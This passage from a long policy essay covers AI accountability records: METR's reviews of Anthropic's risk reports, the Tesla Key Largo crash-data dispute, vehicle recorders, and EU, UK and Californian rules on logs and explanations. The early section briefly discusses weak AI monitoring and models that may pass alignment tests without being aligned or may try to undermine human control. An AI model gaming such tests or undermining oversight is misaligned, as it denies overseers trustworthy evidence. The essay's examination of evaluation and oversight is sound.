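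An accountant could not easily issue that opinion, because it would mean accepting the conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. The opinion is still more informative than a pass. If the models were safe mainly because they were weak, the conclusion stops being reassuring as they improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, and did neither. But anyone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view, and could not have discovered this alone.

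The terms changed that month, when Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic can still require some redactions. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can no longer veto publication.

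Two METR reviews with much deeper access followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

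So the evaluators saw more, but the public could check less of what they saw. That may be unavoidable, and financial audits are similar, since investors never see the auditor's working papers either. But a PCAOB inspector can read those papers and punish the auditor for poor work, and nobody has comparable power over METR's files. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

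### Independence, access, standards and sanctions

| | Financial audit of a US listed company | New York hiring audit | METR's work at Anthropic since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Client pays; law bars financial stakes and much consulting | Auditor may not have a stake in the tool or have helped build it | Anthropic's criteria rule out equity and financial dependence |
| Access | Accounts, staff and confirmations from outsiders | Mostly data from the employer or supplier | Internal tools and non-public data |
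| Standard | Detailed accounting and auditing rules | Set ratios, with no pass mark | Mostly the company's own claims and thresholds |
| Sanctions | Fines, bans and prison | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation | Bad publicity |

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges disputes the entry on METR's independence. Gyges points out that METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Accountants with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point seems the most serious. METR's ties have evidently not stopped it from publishing several unwelcome findings, but a critic that the company can dismiss is in a weaker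 position than a regulator.

The lack of standards may be a more basic problem than the lack of independence, because without agreed standards even a perfectly independent auditor can offer little more than an informed opinion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies do not yet make structured claims that anyone could clearly verify or falsify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to do well on those tests. Cotra wants companies to make their evidence public so that researchers can develop standards, which the November redactions make harder.

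Credit scoring is much easier to audit, because borrowers either repay or they don't. An auditor could choose the test applicants, get their repayment histories directly from a credit agency, and check whether the model's wrongful refusals in each group exceed the regulator's limit. The agency may also have records of how some refused applicants repaid other lenders, which the bank's own data does not include. The regulator could also copy the Gujarat experiment by assigning the auditor at random, paying the auditor from a fund that all banks contribute to, and having someone else repeat part of the work.

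## Who can see the evidence when the manufacturer holds it?

METR can examine Anthropic's models because Anthropic gives it access. People hurt by a product usually have no such arrangement with its manufacturer. After a Tesla killed a young woman in Florida in 2019, her family's lawyers asked the company for the car's recording of the crash. Tesla told them, and later a court, that it did not have the recording, although the car had sent it to Tesla within minutes of the crash.

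### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot controls the car's steering and speed, but the driver has to watch the road and remains legally in charge. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went past a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

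According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the website CarComplaints, McGee immediately admitted to the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He also told the police that the junction had been visible from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds of driving at 62 mph. Tesla says he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. But McGee could not say what the car had detected or whether it could have warned him, so the lawyers needed the car's data to find out.

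### The missing snapshot

When a Tesla crashes, its computer gathers video, sensor readings and other data into a package called a "collision snapshot" and sends it to the company. Electrek (2025), a news site that has strongly criticised Tesla's conduct in the case, reports that McGee's car did this within about three minutes. Tesla's server confirmed that the snapshot had arrived, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, a routine step.

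| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The car sends the snapshot and Tesla's server confirms receipt |
| About June 2019 | A police investigator takes two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician tells him the data is corrupted |
| May 2023 | The family's lawyers begin asking Tesla for the crash data |
| May 2024 | Tesla tells the court it has no car log data beyond what it has handed over |
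| August 2024 | The lawyers get the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol |
| October 2024 | Their expert finds the snapshot and the server's confirmation |

The expert was a self-described hacker known online as greentheonly. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post article, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Tesla had proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. He objected because the computer might install updates and overwrite deleted files when it started up. Instead, he worked in a Starbucks from an exact copy of the computer's memory and found the key data within minutes.

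Tesla said it had looked for the snapshot and not found it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) recounts that Tesla indexes each snapshot under two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip. Searches for both returned nothing, so Tesla concluded that the car had never sent the file. That was a poor inference, because a file can exist without an index entry.

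The family's lawyers accused Tesla of hiding evidence and trying to destroy it, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against the company without a trial. She refused in April 2025, because she did not find enough evidence that Tesla had acted deliberately and because the lawyers now had the data, three months before the trial. But she called Tesla's failure negligent and ordered it to pay what the lawyers and their experts had spent on recovering and testing the snapshot.

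Thadani and Siddiqui describe testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* reports that a Tesla software engineer could not explain how the data was deleted or moved. Tesla says the family's own experts confirmed that nobody had deleted the relevant data. A log of who had moved or deleted files would probably have shown whether the cause was tampering, routine housekeeping or a mistake.

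### What the data proved

The expert used the snapshot to make a video of what the car had detected. The car first marked a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. At 62 mph, those distances are 1.9 and 1.3 seconds from impact. The family's lawyers also said separate log data showed that the radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds, away.

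Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video proved McGee had time to react if he had been watching. The family's lawyer said it proved that the car had not warned him that the road was ending. These claims are compatible, because McGee could have seen the junction long before the car marked anything. If the car had sounded an alert at 170 feet and he had taken a second to respond, he would have had about 80 feet left to brake, enough to slow down considerably but not to stop.

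The main question at the trial was whether the car's design was defective, which neither the video nor any other recording of the crash could show. The family argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that they were watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla answered that no car sold in 2019 had all those features or would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator. To judge these arguments, jurors needed evidence about Tesla's design choices and the rest of the industry.

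### What its absence suggested

The jury also heard a great deal about how Tesla had handled the data. According to Tesla's motion for a new trial (Tesla, 2025), three witnesses testified only about this. Bloom ruled that the evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the family's lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt", meaning that Tesla had behaved as if it knew its car was defective.

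That argument is fairly weak, because a company may lose a file through incompetence or withhold evidence without knowing whether it would help or hurt. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and said the snapshot turned out to be very helpful to its case. Tesla's handling of the file is better evidence of how it treats data requests than of whether Autopilot was safe in 2019. But courts can't ignore missing data, because a company that hid a damaging recording would then benefit.

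Nobody outside the jury knows how much this mattered to its decision. Tesla quotes Mary Cummings, the family's main expert on liability, as telling the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. But the jurors had also heard about other crashes and Elon Musk's promises for the technology, either of which could have given them reason to punish the company.

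### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled separately, and 33% on Tesla. It valued the harm at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. With $200 million in punitive damages, Tesla owed $242.57 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

The verdict shows that a driver's admission need not end the inquiry. Before the trial, the court noted in its *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine* that a car can have a design defect even if its driver was negligent. The victims were also in a better position to recover damages than the driver would have been. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have received nothing.

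Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict would discourage carmakers from adding safety features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. At a minimum, they want the court to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million.

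The same Electrek article seems to confuse two Florida cases when it says that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations over the crash data. The October 2025 order quoted by CleanTechnica (2025) relies on the state's court rules and concerns test records. Tesla produced 123,000 pages of those records nearly two years after the judge's first order, and the judge in that case found that it had acted wilfully.

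### Recorders that show who was driving

The family got the snapshot because an expert could copy an old computer. He told The Washington Post that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he couldn't do the same after a crash today. It would be more reliable for the law to specify what a car must record and how outsiders can read it.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, does this for cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver looks away. Each must have a data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD. It records when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, or stops the car because nobody responded. It also records severe faults and any collision the car detects. Each entry has a date, a time in hours, minutes and seconds and, where relevant, a reason. An invented example might look like this:

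| Time | Event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 17:42:08 | System switches on | – |
| 17:58:31 | System asks the driver to take over | Unplanned event |
| 17:58:36 | System switches off | Driver turned the wheel |
| 17:58:37 | Car detects a collision | – |

The driver was in control at the moment of impact, but had been for only about a second and may have had no chance to avoid the crash. The record shows who was driving, but not who was to blame. The clock may also be off by up to a second, so the regulation requires the recorder to preserve the order of events with the same timestamp.

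Investigators must be able to read the DSSAD through a standard connector, following the manufacturer's instructions, even after a serious crash or a loss of power. The DSSAD must also resist tampering. Under the regulation, national law determines who may see the data.

A DSSAD would have done little to help the Benavides family. Regulation 157 does not cover driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, and nobody disputed that McGee was legally the driver. The more useful facts were what the car detected and what McGee did with the pedals. Many cars have a separate event data recorder for speed, braking and similar measurements. American rules require manufacturers that install one to ensure that a tool for reading it is on sale, and under a 2015 law the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. But the American definition of these recorders excludes video, the most informative part of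 a snapshot, so the rules do not give owners access to it.

In June 2026 the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted global rules for automated driving systems, including those in vehicles with no human driver. The rules extend the requirement for a DSSAD beyond motorway lane-keeping. They also require manufacturers to present a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe, and to monitor and report how the system performs on the road.

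Carmakers have objected to the cost and scope of broader recorders. When the American road safety regulator decided in 2024 to extend pre-crash recording by event data recorders from five seconds to 20, industry groups said this would require new hardware with more memory and backup power. In the UN talks, carmakers wanted the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) to establish only whether the driver or the system was in control, and to leave crash reconstruction to other recorders.

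The cost objection is weak for a list of events. At 100 bytes each, 2,500 entries would take a quarter of a megabyte. Video is much larger, but McGee's car was already collecting it and sending it to Tesla in 2019. The scope objection is more reasonable, because each extra field reveals more about where people went and what they did. But if the recorder shows only who was in control, an injured person still depends on the manufacturer to learn why the system drove as it did.

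### A company in place of the driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it may drive itself, and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and for taking over when the car gives them adequate warning. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from the company.

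The Act also lets the government make a company collect and share data as a condition of authorisation, and demand more later. Withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information can be a crime, and a named individual at the company may be prosecuted too. Specialist inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame, as in aviation. Independent investigators can also produce findings that help a manufacturer. In a Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The public has more reason to believe this finding from the NTSB than from Tesla.

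The Act leaves most details about data to later regulations, and the government aims to have the scheme working in the second half of 2027. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, whose 2022 report led to the Act, thought the UN recorder was too limited for insurance claims. It does not have to record the car's location, and it logs a collision only if the car detects one. A cyclist who says a self-driving car clipped them on a particular street might therefore find no record of the collision. The commissions recommended recording locations and keeping the data for 39 months, because people in Britain usually have three years to sue over an injury.

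None of this would transfer responsibility for a car like McGee's, because the government would not authorise a system that needs constant supervision. But the Act restricts marketing that could lead people to believe such a car can drive itself.

### When the supplier has the logs

The decorator's bank could be in the family's position if model 4.2 ran on the supplier's computers. The bank would owe the decorator an answer, but its records would show only what it sent and the score of 612 it received. The supplier would know which version and settings produced the score, and whether anything went wrong during the calculation. The bank could truthfully tell the decorator that it has no more data, and the decorator has no contract with the supplier.

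The bank has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It can require the supplier to keep logs and old model versions, and to produce them by a deadline. The retention period matters because suppliers of language models often delete customers' requests after about a month, while the Financial Ombudsman Service can consider some complaints up to six years after the event. But a small lender may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms. The decorator probably can't enforce the contract, so they have to rely on the bank to do it.

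The two companies also need a shared reference number for each application. If the supplier scored six of the bank's applications in the same second, the time alone won't identify the decorator's. The supplier could return a signed receipt with that number, the score and the model version, which would remain useful even if the supplier later lost the file. In the Tesla case, the car had kept the server's confirmation, which proved that the company had received the snapshot.

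A regulator with direct access to the supplier would not depend on the bank's contract, and could check whether other lenders' applicants had the same problem. British regulators already have powers over suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. Those powers are mainly meant to prevent failures that could disrupt many firms at once. They would do little for one person refused a loan, so an ombudsman would need a similar right to request individual records.

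Escrow means giving something to a neutral third party that will release it under agreed conditions. Software buyers have long used it to get a program's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. An escrow company could hold a copy of model 4.2 and its settings, and rerun the decorator's application if a court asked. This is practical for a small credit model but much harder for a leading language model, which needs expensive hardware and whose maker would not want to risk its theft. Logs are easier to deposit than models. If McGee's car had sent a second copy of its snapshot to a neutral body, Tesla's failed search would hardly have mattered.

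Suppliers can reasonably object that their logs contain trade secrets. A snapshot may reveal how a car interprets its camera images, and a competitor could learn about a credit model from enough of its inputs and scores. This justifies restricting who sees the data, but not letting the supplier alone decide what is relevant, because a court can appoint an independent expert or limit access to the lawyers and their experts. Secrecy can also harm other claimants. Other people suing Tesla could have learned what to ask for from Bloom's ruling on the snapshot, but it was originally sealed. New EU rules go further by letting courts order disclosure and, if a company refuses, presume that its product was defective.

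Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing whole logs. A car's cameras film passers-by, and the supplier's files may include data on applicants to dozens of other banks. Escrow also creates another copy for someone to steal. Encryption would help, particularly if no single organisation held the whole key. But the decorator is asking for one entry about their own application, and the supplier can hand that over without exposing anyone else's data.

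## What records does the law require, and what follows if they are missing?

The supplier can hand over the decorator's entry only if it recorded one and kept it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act will require records for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including most software that scores people's creditworthiness. The decorator's bank is British, so the Act does not bind it. But suppose a bank in Dublin used the same model to refuse a decorator there, with the same score, pass mark and nine-second review.

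### Automatic logs

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help the provider and the deployer monitor the system and notice when it may endanger people's health, safety or rights, or when it has changed substantially.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs led to a match, and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record.

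A supplier of credit software could therefore argue that a log of errors, version changes and daily average scores is enough, because it shows whether the system as a whole is working. However, such a log would not include the decorator's score of 612 or what the caseworker saw. Article 12 calls for a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, and a credit model's purpose is to judge individuals, so it seems better to read the Article as requiring records of individual decisions. No court has ruled on this.

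Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. A company that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft logging standard from Europe's standards bodies, went out for comment in May. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that a related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, but that neither standard was finished. The European version of ISO/IEC 24970 is planned for publication in June 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*). The draft issued in May is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT's *AI trustworthiness framework* summary, so it probably won't require banks to log the pass mark.

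### Logs for months, documents for years

Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Banks must keep them with the records that financial services law requires, which may mean several years. An employer that sorts job applications with AI might delete its logs after six months, before a rejected candidate learns that software scored them.

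The provider must also write technical documentation before it sells the system, keep it up to date, and hold it for the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation covers the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, and the test results, including any potentially discriminatory effects. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring an engineer's seal. The signatures cover only the tests that someone chose to run.

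Five years after a refusal, an investigator might therefore find a full description of the model but no record of the decision. The documents also cover the supplier's choices better than the bank's. The bank must assess how the model could affect people's rights before first using it, but the Act does not clearly require the bank to record why the risk committee chose 620.

### Does anyone have to prove that a reviewer reviewed?

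Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Dublin caseworker is not allowed to approve anyone below the pass mark, so the bank would probably break this rule if the caseworker were its only overseer. The bank might comply by also appointing a manager who can make exceptions, even if that manager never opened the decorator's file.

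The requirement to be aware of automation bias may not achieve much, since doctors trained to use AI still followed many of the errors planted in a chatbot's answers. The Act also doesn't clearly require evidence that anyone examined a particular case. The exception is again remote biometric identification. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border control from this requirement.

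Companies will still need some evidence if a regulator asks. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many companies think an organisational chart is enough. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they are allowed to decide, what should make them intervene, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

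### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives individuals the right to demand a clear and meaningful explanation of certain decisions. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The preamble, quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* page, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so a nine-second human review would not remove the right.

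The decorator could probably learn from this that the score decided the matter and that the pass mark was 620. The term "main elements" less clearly covers the supplier's choice of training data or the committee's reasons. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the duty to explain falls on the deployer, who may not know why the model scored the decorator at 612.

### When do the duties apply?

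The EU planned to apply most of the rules for high-risk AI from August 2026, but in July 2026 it postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties on logging, documentation and oversight do not apply until those dates.

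The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so the right formally applied from August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A company could reasonably argue that nobody can use the right before then.

A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the supplier can keep selling new copies of it. If model 4.2 is in use before December 2027 and never changes, the Act may never require it to keep a log. Credit models usually need updating as the economy changes, so many will lose the exemption, but suppliers will probably dispute whether retraining on new data is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

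Once the duties apply, regulators can demand to see the logs and fine companies that didn't keep them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies the lower figure applies, so a small supplier with a turnover of €20 million would pay at most €600,000. This fine covers failures to keep logs but not failures to provide the explanation, though individual countries can set their own penalties. The applicant receives none of the fine and has no right under these rules to see the log.

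### When a score is already a decision

European data protection law already covers automated decisions, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In most of these cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision.

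For years it was unclear who owed these protections when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for a customer, and the lender refused the customer a loan. When the customer asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

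The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise people could be left without an explanation from either company, because the lender usually doesn't know how the agency reached the score, and the agency could say it had made no decision.

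The Dublin bank draws on its scores about as strongly as possible, since caseworkers may not approve anyone below the pass mark. If the supplier operates like a credit agency, it would probably owe the decorator these protections. If the bank runs the model itself, the caseworker's click probably wouldn't make the decision human, because under European data protection authorities' guidance a reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the result.

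Other cases will be harder to decide because the court did not set a threshold for "strongly". A lender might approve one in fifty of the applicants who score below its pass mark and argue that its staff make the decisions. Records of overrides and the reasons for them would then be the best evidence for either side.

The British decorator has less protection. A 2025 act allows most decisions made without meaningful human involvement, as long as the person can find out about the decision, respond to it, ask for human intervention and contest it. British courts also don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling.

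### What does the company have to explain?

The Court of Justice returned to credit scores in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because, according to an automated assessment, she was not creditworthy enough. The agency refused to explain the assessment fully, citing trade secrets. The information it did disclose was inconsistent with the refusal, because it suggested that her credit was good.

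Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The court interpreted this as an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Sending the customer a complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The court suggested that the company might instead give her a counterfactual explanation, telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

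Under this approach, the bank could tell the decorator that a higher income would have led to approval without mentioning that a lower pass mark would have too, because income is personal data and the pass mark is not. A court might still find that the pass mark was part of the procedure the bank applied, but the decorator would have to know enough to ask about it.

The court held that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. National law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austrian law had done. The supplier could still be allowed to withhold a particular detail, but it could no longer make that decision itself.

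Neither ruling sets a period for keeping records, but a company cannot describe the procedure it actually applied if it has lost the model version, the settings or the data. The GDPR also requires companies to be able to show that they comply. It lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a breach, though the decorator would have to prove the breach and the harm. It may be easy to prove that an explanation was missing, but much harder to prove that a proper one would have led to a loan.

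### If a machine injures someone

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier to win compensation when evidence is missing, but only for certain kinds of harm. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless.

Suppose a man with diabetes buys a new insulin pump in 2027. The pump's software measures his blood sugar and decides how much insulin to give him. One night he has a severe seizure, and the hospital finds that his blood sugar is dangerously low. He suspects an overdose, but only the manufacturer has the pump's log.

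He would first have to give the court enough facts to make his claim plausible, such as the hospital's measurements and the fact that the pump contains less insulin than it should. The court could then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. It could also take steps to protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the log in a form people can understand.

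If the log shows a normal dose, his claim will probably fail. If the manufacturer has the log but refuses to hand it over, the court must presume that the pump was defective. He still has to show that the defect caused the seizure, but courts presume that too if the injury is typical of the defect, and seizures from low blood sugar are typical of an insulin overdose. The manufacturer can try to disprove either presumption. English law does roughly the reverse and presumes that computers work correctly.

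The outcome is harder to predict if the manufacturer never recorded the dose, or deleted the record before he complained. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, which may not include a deleted log. In the Florida case, Tesla told the court that it did not have the crash data. Under these rules, the parties might first have disputed whether that was true.

He could also show that the pump broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, in which case the court must presume a defect. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the logging equipment the law requires. The AI Act contains a logging requirement, but it applies to medical devices only from August 2028, and not to older models whose design stays the same. Until then, he would need another law that required the pump to keep a log. Alternatively, he could try to persuade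 the court that the technical complexity makes his case excessively difficult to prove and that a defect is likely.

Even after 2028, a manufacturer might equip the pump to keep a log, delete each entry after six months, and claim to have followed the rules, although people usually have three years to sue under the directive. A court could decide that six months was too short for a medical device, because the AI Act requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, but this will be unclear until a court rules on such a case.

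### Why the loan refusal falls outside the directive

The Product Liability Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. Its preamble excludes purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy unless they come with one of those harms. The decorator lost the chance to borrow money, so the presumption of a defect does not help. Even if the refusal led to diagnosed depression, the decorator would have to argue that the credit model was unsafe, and a wrong score does not easily fit that description.

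The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have covered more of these cases. It would have applied to fault-based claims for any kind of harm that national law compensates. If a defendant disobeyed a court's order to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, the court would also have presumed that the breach had affected the system's output.

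The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The decorator may not have lost much, since the proposal created no new right to compensation and negligence claims are poorly suited to refused loans. The proposal would have made more difference to people who already had a claim but could not get the evidence for it.

EU law already does something similar in discrimination cases. In 1989 the Court of Justice ruled on a case about Danfoss, a Danish company whose staff could not see the criteria for their pay supplements. Men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The court held that if a pay system is totally opaque and women earn less on average across a fairly large group, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate.

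The 2012 case of Galina Meister is closer to an automated refusal. A company twice rejected her for a job and would not say whom it had hired. The court held that she had no right to see the other candidate's file, but that the company's refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence of discrimination.

Discrimination against self-employed people is generally legal, so the decorator could use this reasoning only by showing a link to a protected characteristic. If most of the self-employed applicants the bank refuses belong to one ethnic minority, the bank might have to justify its model, but the decorator would need data on hundreds of other applicants to discover this pattern.

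### Two Californian rules

California's rules on keeping records of automated decisions are in some ways stricter than the AI Act's. Since October 2025, the state's employment discrimination rules have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This includes the data that goes into the system, the results, and the data used to develop or customise it for that employer. The rules also treat evidence of testing for bias, or the lack of it, as relevant to a discrimination claim, so a rejected candidate can cite an employer's failure to test its software.

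Privacy rules that took effect in January 2026 require many larger businesses to assess the risks before they use automated systems for significant decisions about people. The record of each assessment must name the people who reviewed or approved it, and at least one of them must have a say in whether the business goes ahead. From 2028, a senior executive must attest under penalty of perjury that the business has carried out its assessments.

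| Rule | Record | Minimum period | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs | Six months | Only for remote biometric identification |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation | Ten years | Those responsible for the tests |
| California employment rules | Inputs, results and data used to customise the system | Four years | Not specifically |
| California privacy rules | Risk assessments | Five years, or as long as the use continues if that is longer | Those who reviewed or approved the assessment |

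California's privacy rules would be the most useful for identifying the executive in the loan case, and the employment rules are the best model for preserving the evidence of one decision. Neither would apply to the loan refusal. The privacy rules exempt much of the data that banks hold, because a federal law covers it, and the employment rules don't cover lending. A separate federal rule requires American lenders to keep most consumer loan applications, and the information they used to judge them, for 25 months.

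### Require the record, or presume the worst?

Lawmakers have two main ways to deal with missing evidence. They can require companies to keep records in advance, as the AI Act and California do, or make a company's failure to produce evidence count against it in court, as the Product Liability Directive does.

Requiring records works better than changing the burden of proof when nobody notices the harm. Most refused applicants never sue, so a change to that burden does nothing for them. A regulator with the logs could compare hundreds of refusals and find the problem with self-employed applicants even if nobody complained. But this depends on the regulator looking, which New York City mostly failed to do with its law on hiring software. It also depends on lawmakers knowing in advance which records will be useful. When they don't, they can write requirements as vague as those in Article 12.

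A presumption doesn't require lawmakers to specify which records to keep. Each company must decide which records it would need to defend itself, and it usually knows its product better than the regulator does. The presumption is also reasonable when the company clearly has the record. A manufacturer whose log shows a normal insulin dose has good reason to produce it, so a court can fairly suspect a manufacturer that refuses to produce its log.

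A company may pay less in damages if it can avoid creating records. Suppose ten people sue a manufacturer for €100,000 each, and its product caused the harm in four cases. Without logs, perhaps one of the four could prove it, so the manufacturer would pay €100,000. With logs, all four could, and it would pay €400,000. The manufacturer therefore saves €300,000 by recording nothing. If courts presumed a defect whenever a log was missing, it might have to pay all ten people, or €1 million, and keeping logs would be cheaper. But six of those payments would be for harm that the product did not cause.

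The two approaches work best together. If the law requires a particular record, a company knows what it must keep and has less reason to complain when a court holds a missing record against it. The EU has partly combined them by presuming that a product is defective if it lacks the required logging equipment. It should probably extend the presumption to cases where a company deleted logs it had a duty to keep, and require companies to keep logs for as long as people can sue. A company that loses its logs in a fire could still offer other evidence.

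### Objections from small firms

Small companies object that much of the expense does not depend on a company's size. A supplier with eight employees may need nearly the same technical documentation as one with 8,000, and has nobody whose job is to write it. The original Act let small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extended this to larger ones. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) gives the new limits as fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million. The simplified form must still cover the same subjects, so it may save less work than its name suggests.

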